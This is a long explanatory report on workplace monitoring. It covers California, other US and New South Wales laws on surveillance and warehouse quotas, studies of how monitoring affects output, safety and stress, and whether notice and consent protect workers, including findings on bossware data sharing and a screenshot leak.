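California's AB 1331 passed only after legislators had removed most of it. The successive versions appear in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026). Legislators first dropped the duty to switch off monitoring tools when workers were off duty, then workers' right to sue, and finally every protected area except bathrooms. They also dropped a ban on compulsory implants, although a 2007 state law already prohibits forcing anyone to have an identification device implanted.

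The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) reproduces, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits employers from using any surveillance tool to monitor employees in a workplace bathroom without a court order. Employees may also leave monitoring devices outside. The law has several exceptions:

- An employer may check its tools for a worker's "one-time entry and exit".
- A worker whom the law requires to stay available during a break has no right to leave her device behind.
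- An employer may require a badge or personal alarm inside for identification, safety or opening a locked bathroom, as long as the device records no sound or video and contains no artificial intelligence.
- An employer is not liable if a worker chooses to take a device in.
- Employers may carry out monitoring that other laws require, and some aircraft and defence work is exempt.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. California already banned audio and video recording in workplace restrooms and changing rooms, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Workplace surveillance* (2025). The new law will therefore mainly affect badges, phones and wearables that record location or movement.

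A 2025 version of AB 1331 would also have barred employers from collecting data on how often workers used the bathroom, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Without that clause, the law does little for the hypothetical warehouse worker. She can leave her scanner outside the bathroom, but it will record the same fourteen-minute gap, and AB 1331 doesn't stop her employer from counting it against her.

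### Warehouse quota laws

Under safety law, a factory may not leave a blade unguarded even if its workers have agreed to the risk, and supporters of limits on pace want the law to treat dangerous targets the same way. Their argument depends on evidence that monitored targets injure people, but not on whether counting a worker's scans invades privacy.

California passed the first American law on warehouse quotas, AB 701, in 2021. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. They must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the penalty for falling short. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, following safety rules or using the toilet, including the time it takes to walk there. They also may not punish anyone for missing a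 quota they did not disclose.

A worker who believes a quota has broken these rules can ask for the last 90 days of her own speed data. If her employer punishes her within 90 days of her first request in a year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

Suppose the hypothetical worker spent her fourteen-minute gap going to the toilet. If her employer excludes those minutes, her 630 scans took about 6.8 hours instead of seven, and her pace rises from 90 an hour to 93, still below the score of 95 that triggers a warning. The law doesn't require the employer to allow for heavy items or a jammed conveyor unless keeping up would mean missing a break or violating a safety rule. It also doesn't cap the number of scans, so an employer could raise the target to 110 if workers could meet it without giving up these protections.

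New York passed a similar law in 2022, Minnesota and Washington in 2023, and Oregon in 2024. Washington's law lists more activities that a quota must allow time for, including fetching tools and safety equipment. Minnesota requires the state to investigate a warehouse if its injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. In California, a rate 50% above the average only requires the Labor Commissioner to consider investigating. Senator Ed Markey introduced a federal bill on warehouse quotas in May 2024, but it did not pass in that Congress.

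### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

In February 2026 New South Wales went beyond warehouses, amending its Work Health and Safety Act to cover "digital work systems", meaning any algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator, sets out the new rules in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*.

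The amendment adds two duties. The first requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. This protects anyone whose work the business influences or directs, so it can reach contractors too. The second duty applies when a system allocates work. The bill's text, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), lists four risks that the business must consider:

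- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

The law firm Holding Redlich (2026) says a business cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a vendor or client whose algorithm allocates the work. But if the hypothetical warehouse's software only counted scans and a supervisor assigned the work, the second duty might not apply. Under the first duty, the employer would still have to consider whether using the score to enforce 100 scans an hour endangered anyone. The American quota laws apply a narrower test of whether the target leaves room for breaks, toilet visits and safety rules.

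The amendment also lets union officials who hold a safety entry permit inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach of safety law. They must give at least 48 hours' notice but no more than 14 days', and the business must give them reasonable assistance. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*, another law firm's explanation, puts the maximum fine for refusing access at A$66,770 for a company and A$13,310 for an individual. Breaches of the safety duties fall under the Act's general offences, and in the most serious cases a company can be fined millions of dollars.

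SafeWork NSW, the regulator, says most of this is not yet in force. Only the provisions about preparing guidelines and reviewing the law began in February. It says the rest will start on dates the government announces after SafeWork has published guidelines on union inspections. Holding Redlich thinks the two duties could start before then. The law firm Lander & Rogers (2026) reports that consultation on the guidelines was still under way in June 2026.

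The state may also have to review the law soon. A national safety review in October 2026 proposed new protections from AI and workplace surveillance, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). If Australia's model safety laws come to address the same issues, the state's minister must review the amendment against them.

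### Whether bans go out of date

A law that names current devices may not account for later ones. AB 1331 likely has this problem. It lets employers require workers to carry a badge or alarm in the bathroom only if the device contains no artificial intelligence. If manufacturers add simple AI to ordinary alarms, perhaps to reduce false alerts, employers will not be able to require hospital staff to carry them in the bathroom.

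Defenders of bans can answer that a law should define a banned tool by what it does. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring lie detector tests. It covers voice stress analysers and any similar device used to judge a person's honesty, and workers cannot sign away its protection in an employment contract. Congress has not had to rewrite it for each new machine. The main federal law on genetic discrimination has also applied to a case its drafters probably did not imagine. Ajunwa and colleagues recount that two workers won $2.2 million in 2015 after their employer demanded DNA samples to find out who had been leaving faeces in the workplace.

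Limits on pace depend even less on the technology. California's quota law applies whether an employer counts tasks with a scanner or a clipboard. The New South Wales amendment is more vulnerable because it singles out digital systems. In Mondaq's *Michael Byrnes is quoted in the article*, Celia Antonovsky, chair of the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, objects that fatigue and psychological injury are the same whether a person or a machine assigns the task. The state's general safety duty already covers targets a supervisor sets by hand, but the new list of risks does not.

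### Whether bans catch useful tools

If break-room cameras deter the thefts and fights that CalChamber described, banning them, as early versions of AB 1331 would have done, could have harmed some of the workers the bill was supposed to protect. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips warned in *The 3 Biggest Concerns for California Employers* that it might be unclear when managers without fixed hours were "off duty".

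Exceptions can deal with much of this. The polygraph law exempts security firms and lets other employers, under strict conditions, test particular workers while investigating a theft. A break-room rule could likewise allow visible cameras for safety but forbid employers from using the footage to time people's breaks. One 2025 version of AB 1331 allowed cameras in some areas under conditions, but the opposition continued, which suggests employers were objecting to more than the loss of safety cameras.

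Some workers also benefit from programmes that a ban would end. Ajunwa and colleagues reply that people could still choose to buy fitness trackers and productivity apps for themselves. But they would lose the insurance discount, which may be worth hundreds of dollars a year to a healthy worker. Supporters of a ban have to accept that loss, or argue that the discount is partly funded by colleagues who pay more because they keep their health private.

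### Whether employers can relabel what they do

In January 2016, journalists at the *Daily Telegraph* in London found small boxes under their desks that detected heat and movement. Management said the boxes were there to improve energy efficiency, but they could also show who was at their desk. Staff and union protests forced the newspaper to remove them. A ban on tracking individuals at their desks would have applied whatever the purpose, while a law against monitoring for performance might not have helped, since the newspaper had given a different reason.

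Limits on pace are easier to evade because they depend on what counts as a quota. In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon for failing to give workers at two warehouses written descriptions of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas but compared workers with their peers. Ranking can put more pressure on workers than a fixed quota, because each person's target rises when her colleagues speed up and she has no figure to challenge.

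Legislators can write broader definitions. New York and Minnesota also treat a standard as a quota if the employer divides workers' time into time on and off task and can penalise them for the result. That would probably cover an idle-time score with no hourly target. The New South Wales phrase "excessive or unreasonable metrics" is even broader and could include a ranking.

Wider wording makes it harder for employers to know in advance what the law forbids. Greenwood (2026), in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, writes for the employers' group Business NSW that key terms in the amendment still need defining. The amendment's supporters can point out that safety law has long relied on broad standards such as "reasonably practicable", which regulators and courts make more specific over time. But SafeWork's forthcoming guidelines cover how union officials inspect a system, not what makes a metric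 excessive, so employers and workers may have to wait for a prosecution or industrial dispute to find out.

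## What monitoring does to output, safety and workers

Whether a metric is excessive depends partly on how it affects the people it measures. Defenders of employer discretion say monitoring raises output and prevents losses. Critics say it makes workers ill, injures them and often fails to improve their work. The best evidence for the defenders' view comes from restaurants, hospitals and minibuses, where researchers could compare similar workplaces with and without a monitoring tool.

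### Theft in American restaurants

A server who takes cash for a drink can move it to the bill of a new table that has ordered the same drink, and keep the first customer's money. Restaurant Guard, a program from the till supplier NCR, detects six such patterns and sends managers a weekly report naming the servers involved.

Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, analysed up to two years of sales at 392 restaurants in 38 states. All of them adopted the program during that time, on dates set mainly by NCR's installation schedule, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting for it. Detected theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Weekly revenue rose by about 7%, or $2,975.

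The increase in revenue was more than 100 times the drop in detected theft. Pierce and colleagues think servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, and tips did rise slightly as a share of the bill. But the program reported only blatant theft, so some of the extra revenue may be money that servers had previously stolen undetected. Managers rarely fired anyone over the reports, and the published version of *Cleaning House* attributes the gains mainly to staff changing their behaviour rather than to turnover.

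The restaurants did not adopt the program at random, and the vendor supplied the data. Few restaurants were left for comparison by the end of the period, but the results held when the researchers dropped the final weeks. A bigger problem for applying the results elsewhere is that tipped servers earn more when they sell more. A warehouse worker on an hourly wage has no such reason to respond to monitoring by working harder.

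### Hand hygiene in hospitals

Hospital staff clean their hands less than half as often as they should. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) studied 71 units at 42 American hospitals where staff wore badges that recorded their use of sanitiser dispensers. The units started using the badges at different times over three years, so the researchers could compare early adopters with later ones.

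Hospital staff used hand-hygiene dispensers an average of 28.4 times a day per bed before individual tracking began, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. The average jumped to 46 when tracking began and kept rising until the twentieth month. By the end of the third year it had fallen back to its first-month level, still well above the rate before tracking. Use rose most in units where colleagues already expected one another to clean their hands.

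When nine of the units later stopped the monitoring, their hand hygiene fell below its level before monitoring began. The researchers suspect that three years of tracking had weakened the staff's own motivation. But nine units is a small sample, and units that abandon a system may have other problems. The study also measured dispenser use, which is only a rough guide to the number of infections prevented.

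Other hospital studies are less encouraging. JBI's *Hand Hygiene Monitoring Technology* (2021), an evidence summary for health workers, describes a randomised trial in which individual feedback and live reminders raised compliance by 6.8%. A weaker study of a system that gave only group feedback found no difference. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system*, by Levin, Razon and colleagues, describes an intensive care unit that tried electronic bracelets and eventually removed the system.

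### Minibuses in Kenya

The strongest of the three designs is a randomised trial in Nairobi, where minibus drivers owe the vehicle's owner a fixed sum each day and keep any fares above it. Because the owner pays for repairs, a driver gains by taking a rough shortcut around traffic even if it damages the vehicle.

Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, fitted trackers to 255 minibuses and gave about half the owners an app that showed the vehicle's location, hours, distance and safety alerts. Drivers in both groups knew about the trackers, so the trial measured the effect of giving owners access to the data, beyond any effect of having a tracker on board.

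Kenyan transit owners with a monitoring app had roughly 45% lower repair costs and almost 14% higher profits by the fourth month than owners without it, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). They also lowered the daily sum they demanded from drivers by about 5%. But their drivers spent about 10% more time on the road to bring in the same revenue, in a trade where 14-hour days are common.

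The trial's earlier findings don't support UC Santa Cruz's description of the results as good for public safety. Kelley's *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth* reports no change in the frequency of speeding, sharp braking and similar events. Drivers mainly spent less time on bumpy routes that damaged the vehicle. Speeding alerts and sharp braking fell, by 33% and 17%, only when the researchers paid some drivers about $6 a day to drive safely.

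It is also unclear whether drivers were better off. At the end, 98% said they preferred working with the device, mostly because owners trusted them more. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021) reported a similar result in an earlier version of the study, *Monitoring in Target Contracts*. They drew it from a text-message survey that 60% of drivers answered, and cautioned that some drivers may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Using an economic model of the job, they estimated that monitoring left each driver worse off by the equivalent of $31, about 7% of what the arrangement was worth to him, and the owner better off by $41. When they fitted the model to more of the trial's results, they estimated that both gained.

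### What studies find on average

These studies concern tools that worked in particular places. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 63 studies covering 70 separate groups of people to find the typical effect. It expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means no link with monitoring and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

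| Outcome | All studies | Laboratory | Field | With feedback to the worker | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Breaking workplace norms | 0.09 | Too few studies | Not separated | Too few studies | Too few studies |

Monitoring had no overall link with performance, and none of the performance figures in the table differs reliably from zero. It had a small but real link with stress, with a correlation of 0.11. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of that size would mean that about 59% of the monitored workers were more stressed than the average unmonitored worker, compared with 50% if there were no link.

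Although the average correlation between monitoring and performance is near zero, the spread of results suggests that the true correlation ranges from about −0.2 in some settings to 0.2 in others. Siegel and colleagues left out the hand-hygiene studies because cleaning one's hands is a single, well-defined behaviour and most jobs involve many, so their conclusion is compatible with the hospital results.

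The evidence that monitoring increases stress comes from field studies, most of which only compared monitored and unmonitored workers. The difference may reflect the jobs themselves, because simple, repetitive work is easier to monitor and may be stressful anyway. Laboratory studies, nearly all of them experiments that can show cause and effect, found no increase in stress on average. But they may understate the harm, because a researcher watches participants for only a few minutes. One experiment had students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, whereas employees may be watched for years by someone who can dismiss them.

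*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. The later published version covered 94 groups with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that monitored workers were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively. The two meta-analyses draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent analyses would provide. That research is also old, since half the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier.

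### Rule-breaking under monitoring

The link between monitoring and broken rules seems to contradict the restaurant study. One explanation is that employers monitor more closely where staff already misbehave.

Thiel and colleagues tested another explanation in *Stripped of Agency* (2021). They first surveyed about 100 American employees. Those who were monitored reported more unapproved breaks, deliberately slow work and theft of office equipment. The researchers then gave about 200 other employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more and felt less responsible for their own conduct. Workers who thought their employer treated them fairly were less affected.

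The experiment shows that monitoring can cause misconduct, though a short task for researchers involves lower stakes than a job. It is compatible with the restaurant result, because Restaurant Guard could detect the thefts it was meant to stop and servers had a legitimate way to make up the lost income. An employer that tracks mouse movements to deter theft has neither advantage.

### Electronic logs in trucking

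American truck drivers may generally drive for no more than 11 hours before a long rest. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic device connected to the engine. The federal regulator predicted that the change would save 26 lives a year.

In *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021), Scott, Balthrop and Miller used inspection and crash records to compare small trucking companies, many of which had to install electronic logging devices, with the largest ones, which mostly had them already. The small companies' drivers broke the hours rules much less often, but their crashes did not fall. Inspectors also caught more of them speeding or driving unsafely in other ways, probably because drivers who could no longer exceed the hours limits tried to cover the same distance in less time.

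The regulator did not choose at random which companies had to change, and crashes are rare enough that the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a device makes work safer because it enforces a safety rule. Most drivers were still paid by the mile, so they lost money whenever they slowed down.

Truck computers have raised output more. Kelley and colleagues cite work by the economist Thomas Hubbard, who estimated that in 1997 advanced on-board computers raised capacity use by 13% on the trucks that had them. Hubbard attributed the gain largely to better dispatching, since a company that knows where its trucks are can find them another load nearby. An employer can get this benefit from location data without scoring drivers.

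### Injuries in closely monitored warehouses

Warehouse workers who lift and twist too quickly can injure their backs and shoulders, and scanners let employers enforce a fast pace. Most of the evidence concerns Amazon. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated from Amazon's reports to the federal safety regulator that the company's American warehouses had 6.8 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2021. The rate at other warehouses was 3.3.

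This difference is large, but it can't show how much monitoring contributes. Other warehouses use scanners too, and Amazon's differ from them in size, staff turnover and use of robots. Some employers may also record injuries more fully than others. Robots alone could distort the comparison. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor injuries than its conventional ones.

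In *Pain Points* (2023), a survey by researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, 41% of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers said they had been injured on the job, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the past month because of pain or exhaustion. The researchers recruited people through social media advertisements, which may have attracted those with a grievance. Amazon dismissed the survey for this reason and said the groups behind it had an ulterior motive.

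Amazon's own evidence comes closest to isolating the effect of enforcing a pace. In 2020 an Amazon team studied a period early in the pandemic when the company stopped disciplining workers for missing speed targets. The team linked speed to injuries and recommended making the pause permanent, but executives refused. The majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, led by Senator Bernie Sanders, published the internal company documents in December 2024 in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*.

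Amazon replied that a second team had reviewed this analysis and found it invalid. It accused the committee of relying on selective and outdated information, and said its injury rates had improved substantially since 2019. It also pointed to the Washington state ruling that cleared it of imposing a hazardous pace. Even without the dispute, the internal analysis would be hard to interpret because the pandemic changed much else in the warehouses at the same time. But a company that tracks every scan and records every injury could properly test whether targets affect injuries by relaxing the targets at randomly chosen sites, which outsiders can't do without its cooperation.

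Interviews help explain how monitoring workers' pace could lead to injuries, though not how often it does. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers and followed workers' online discussions over two years. They found that managers had to step in to resolve gaps between the labour the system tracked and the labour people actually did, and that workers had developed "tricks" for dealing with the metrics. Workers have a reason to rush heavy or awkward tasks that the system doesn't count.

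### Stress and mental health

California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026), a policy brief from the University of California, San Francisco, argues for banning continuous monitoring. It cites American Psychological Association figures showing that 56% of monitored workers feel stressed at work, compared with 40% of unmonitored workers. It also cites research linking high levels of monitoring to anxiety and depression.

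These are only correlations. Call-centre staff, for example, deal with angry customers as well as monitoring software, and a simple comparison counts the stress from both as an effect of the software. Workers who are already anxious may also notice monitoring more. California Labor Lab describes the findings as "associations", but in parts of its brief it treats them as proof of harm. It also states that monitoring has not been found to improve performance, citing a study of remote workers' psychological safety. The restaurant and minibus results show that this claim is too broad.

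Clinical evidence is thinner than survey evidence. Most of the stress studies that Siegel and colleagues reviewed relied on people's own reports of exhaustion or burnout, and only some measured bodily signs such as pulse. Such studies can detect strain, but they can't show how many cases of depression a ban on monitoring would prevent. To find that out, researchers would need to follow workers' medical records before and after their employers introduced monitoring, and compare them with the records of similar workers whose employers did not.

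Field studies repeatedly find more stress among monitored workers. Monitoring could plausibly cause this by, for example, adding pressure and reducing workers' control over their work. The size of the harm is less certain than its existence, but an employer that finds no gain in output from a monitoring tool has little reason to accept even a small increase in stress.

### Monitoring with AI

Most of this research concerns tools that count or record. AI systems can also continuously evaluate what a worker says or writes, which might make monitoring either more accurate or more oppressive.

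Schlund and Zitek's *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (2024) reports four experiments on reactions to AI monitoring, with nearly 1,200 participants. In one, people brainstormed ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI supposedly monitored them. Both monitors told them to produce more ideas. More than 30% of those monitored by AI criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those monitored by a person. The AI group also produced fewer ideas. The negative reactions weakened when the researchers described the AI as a source of feedback to help people improve. The experiments isolated the effect of AI well, but the participants were not in long-term jobs and may have reacted partly to its novelty.

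Newer studies of real workplaces mostly rely on workers' accounts. For *It's Always a Losing Game* (2025), Sum, Shi and Fox analysed 200 Reddit posts and interviewed ten people about monitoring tools, some of which used AI. Workers described stress and distrust, and one wrote that people sacrificed quality and safety to improve their times. The researchers chose posts with more comments than usual, and 70 of the 200 came from the "antiwork" forum, so the sample probably leans towards bad experiences. The posts also date from 2019 to 2022, before many of today's AI products existed.

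Randomised trials of AI monitoring in ordinary jobs are still rare, so there is little direct evidence for vendors' promises of higher productivity or for critics' claims that AI is worse than older tools. Tools marketed as able to read emotions may also get those emotions wrong.

### Whether the tool measures the whole job

In the successful examples, the employer wanted to change one behaviour, such as servers transferring drinks to other bills, and could measure it fairly directly. Most monitoring has broader aims. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work* (2025), Molnar's review for Ontario's privacy commissioner, reports that a disproportionate amount of monitoring aims to control workers and raise productivity.

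Productivity in most jobs has several parts, and workers pressed on one may neglect the others. Truckers, for example, obeyed the hours rules but drove faster. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth describes call-centre workers who ask confused customers unnecessary questions to satisfy the software that assesses them. In both cases, an employer looking only at its dashboard would see an improvement.

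A measure can also be useful when it covers only part of a job. Siegel and colleagues mention a field experiment in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target. Fuel is a cost the airline can measure exactly, and captains kept the authority to carry more when safety required it. A warehouse worker usually has no authority to let her scan rate drop so that she can lift a heavy box safely.

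### Whether employers coach or punish

Many researchers advise employers to use monitoring to help workers improve rather than to catch them out. The evidence for this is stronger for driving than for other work. In a 2017 study for the US government's workplace safety institute, Bell, Taylor and colleagues fitted cameras to commercial vehicles. Some drivers got only a warning light after a risky manoeuvre, while others also reviewed the footage with a supervisor. Risky driving fell significantly more among the coached drivers. The light alone made little difference compared with no feedback. The study measured risky manoeuvres, so it could not show how many crashes the coaching prevented.

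Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring systems that gave workers feedback were associated with more stress and lower satisfaction than systems that did not. Feedback does not always include coaching, since a screen may show a worker that she is 7% behind without helping her catch up. The negative correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was also stronger where workers had performance targets (−0.25) than where they had none (−0.08), although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Too few studies had examined monitoring meant to help workers develop to show whether it avoids these effects.

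When a company collects detailed records for coaching, a new manager can later use them for discipline. Workers who expect this have reason to treat the system as a threat from the start. A rule limiting later uses of the data could therefore protect workers and make coaching more effective.

### Whether workers have a say

Workers may accept a measure more readily if they helped choose it, but the direct evidence is limited. The encouraging OECD experiment described earlier covered only three German firms. Results from the hospital units with strong norms suggest that monitoring works better when it supports something staff already believe in, but those units may also have had better managers.

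*The Transparency Paradox* (2012), by the management scholar Ethan Bernstein, describes an experiment in a Chinese mobile phone factory that suggests why some freedom from observation can help the employer too. Workers there had found faster ways to assemble phones but hid them when managers were watching, because explaining an unapproved method was more trouble than following the official one. When the researchers hung curtains around some production lines, output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%. The managers had been watching in person, so the result may not apply fully to monitoring by software. But a scanner or screen recorder that flags every departure from the standard method as a fault gives workers the same reason to hide their improvements.

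## Whether notice and consent protect workers

The workers in the Chinese phone factory could hide their methods because they saw their managers coming, but people monitored by software usually find out only if their employer tells them. Defenders of employer discretion think the law needs to do little more than require employers to disclose monitoring, because informed workers can look after their own interests. Critics reply that workers rarely learn enough to do so, and that many could not act on the information even if they had it.

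### How notice is supposed to work

A worker who knows her employer records her screen can object, alone or with colleagues. She can also adapt by keeping messages from her doctor on her own phone, or she can quit.

The option to leave matters even if few workers use it. Suppose two warehouses pay $20 an hour, and most workers would want another dollar before they accepted a pace score for every shift. If one warehouse introduces scores and says so, it will lose staff to the other unless it raises pay to $21. Economists call the extra dollar a compensating differential. The warehouse will keep the scores only if they are worth more to it than that. Workers who don't read the notice can also benefit, because an employer that raises pay to keep those who do will usually pay their colleagues the same.

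In a Kenyan minibus trial, owners who could see the tracking data asked drivers for about 5% less money each day. But those drivers also worked longer hours, and each negotiated with the vehicle's owner rather than with a large company.

The argument that notice and consent protect workers holds only if the notice is accurate, workers know what will happen to the records later, and there are other jobs with less monitoring that they can afford to take. A warehouse worker who accepts a scanner for tracking stock has not agreed on what she should be paid for a score that could follow her to her next job. If she doesn't know about the scores, or if other warehouses use them too, she has no way to get higher pay in return for being scored.

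### Why European regulators rarely accept consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. Even if her employer has made no threat, a worker asked to consent to screen recording has to guess whether refusing will hurt her chances of promotion. Because the employer must prove that consent was valid, it would have to show that she could have refused without being penalised.

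Workers can withdraw consent at any time, so an employer that relied on it would have to stop recording any worker who did so, including one who was stealing. An employer that needs the recordings therefore needs another legal ground.

Consent can still be valid when workers can refuse without being penalised. The guidelines give the example of a film crew visiting an office, where staff who don't want to appear in the background can use equivalent desks elsewhere. German law also allows for consent that brings the worker an advantage, such as permission to use a company computer for personal purposes.

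An employer can break the law by asking for consent it does not need. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined PwC's local business €150,000 after it had staff sign consent forms for the use of their data. The company relied on other legal grounds, so the forms misled employees into thinking they had a choice.

The rule stops employers from relying on workers' consent, but they can still justify monitoring on another ground, usually their legitimate interests. Believers in freedom of contract may find this patronising, since it prevents adults from agreeing to monitoring on terms they like. Some workers who would gladly have accepted monitoring for higher pay do lose that option, but the rule protects colleagues who would have signed because they were afraid not to. American law mostly takes the opposite approach, treating a signed policy as consent even if the worker would have lost her job by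 refusing.

### What nine monitoring platforms sent to other companies

Researchers can test whether disclosures are accurate by capturing the data that monitoring software sends. *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine products this way, including Hubstaff, Deputy, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. The researchers came from Northeastern, Vanderbilt, Columbia and Berkeley, and some had worked for federal consumer protection agencies.

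The researchers signed up with each vendor as an employer, set up the software for a worker, and logged in as that worker. While using the websites and apps, they intercepted the internet traffic with HTTP Toolkit, an open-source program, to see what each product sent and where. They compared the results with the vendors' privacy policies and terms of service.

All nine products sent identifying details, such as a user's name, email address and company, to outside companies within a single session. Kaplan and colleagues counted 121 instances, and the recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the mobile advertising company AppLovin. Managers' accounts produced 76 of these and workers' accounts 45, so employers who choose this software expose their own details too. Sharing was far more common in browsers (104 instances) than in mobile apps (39), with some overlap between the two.

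The products also sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses, device details and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Each product contacted between 14 and 54 of them. In its announcement, Northeastern University described the recipients as "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies". This overstates the results, because one company can own several domains and some recipients, such as the payment processor Stripe, provide ordinary services to websites.

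Only two vendors, Hubstaff and Time Doctor, named any recipients of the data in their public documents, and both omitted some that the researchers had observed. An employer could therefore tell its staff everything in those documents and still give incomplete notice. American notice laws do little to prevent this, because they require employers to disclose that they monitor, but not where a vendor sends the data.

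Three of the products could also track a worker's precise location while the app ran in the background, potentially after she had clocked out. Three could require access to a phone's motion sensors before letting her clock in. The study does not show how many employers use these features.

### Account details and monitoring records

Two vendors disputed the findings in statements to The Verge, a technology news site. Deputy's chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale, said the researchers seemed to have confused marketing cookies on the company's public website with its secure app for employees (Feiner, *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses*). Stephanie Nguyen, who led the study, replied that the team had followed a worker's path from the login button onwards. She said names, emails and company names went to third parties whenever anyone used the app.

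Time Doctor's first reply to the researchers was written by a chatbot. A spokesperson later told Feiner that the company used standard marketing tools, including Meta's, but did not share activity records, screenshots or web usage with advertising platforms or data brokers. Two other vendors gave no real answer before publication. When I Work asked the researchers to resend the findings, and Hubstaff promised to reply later, according to Northeastern Global News' *Companies share workers’ information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (2026).

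Time Doctor's denial is compatible with the study, whose main findings concern account details and data about devices and connections, not screenshots or keystroke logs. The category "web pages visited" is harder to interpret, because a tracker on a web page normally reports the page it is on. The data may therefore have covered the vendor's own pages rather than everything a worker looked at.

Account details reveal less than a screenshot, but they can be useful to outsiders. Companies use email addresses to link records about the same person, and some firms sell a service that matches an email address to a name, home address and phone number. Login times can reveal someone's working hours. But the researchers could not observe what the recipients did with the data, and test accounts on nine products cannot show how the whole industry behaves.

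Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *'Bossware' Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* urges legislators to go beyond notice and consent by banning the sale or sharing of worker data, its indefinite retention and the collection of sensitive information. The paper's findings alone do not establish the need for bans, because a stricter disclosure rule could deal with incomplete privacy policies. The case for a ban also depends on workers being unable to act on full disclosure. A worker who has to clock in through an app probably couldn't refuse to use it after learning that it contacts 54 domains. A ban on all sharing would still need exceptions for services such as hosting and payroll.

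### The leak of 21 million screenshots

Monitoring records can also reach outsiders by accident. WorkComposer is a program that logs employees' activity and takes regular screenshots. In April 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 21 million of these screenshots in an unsecured online storage folder. The images showed emails, chats and passwords. Anyone online could view new ones in real time, according to Tom's Guide's *More than 21 million employee screenshots leaked from WorkComposer workplace surveillance app*. WorkComposer, which claims more than 200,000 active users, secured the folder after Cybernews contacted it. Criminals might have found the images earlier, according to TechRadar's *Top employee monitoring app leaks 21 million screenshots on thousands of users*.

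Notice could not have prevented the leak of workers' screenshots. A worker might accept that her manager will see her screen, but her employer cannot warn her about a leak that nobody planned. Her screenshots may also include messages from a client, who probably received no notice. Taking fewer screenshots and deleting them sooner would have reduced the harm, whatever the workers had signed.

### What workers know and how they resist

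Workers in the interviews and Reddit posts that Sum and colleagues analysed often did not know how their employers' systems worked or used their data. They responded by comparing experiences with other workers, quitting, fooling the software or deliberately working slowly. Call-centre workers in earlier research had pretended to be on a call or kept lines open after customers hung up.

Some of this fits the argument for notice, since workers who knew about monitoring did adapt and some left. But fooling the software rarely improves the terms of work. It gives the employer bad data, and workers who are caught risk discipline. Sum and colleagues see workers' reliance on these individual tactics as a sign of how little power they had. Their study was not designed to measure how often people quit or whether employers raised pay in response.

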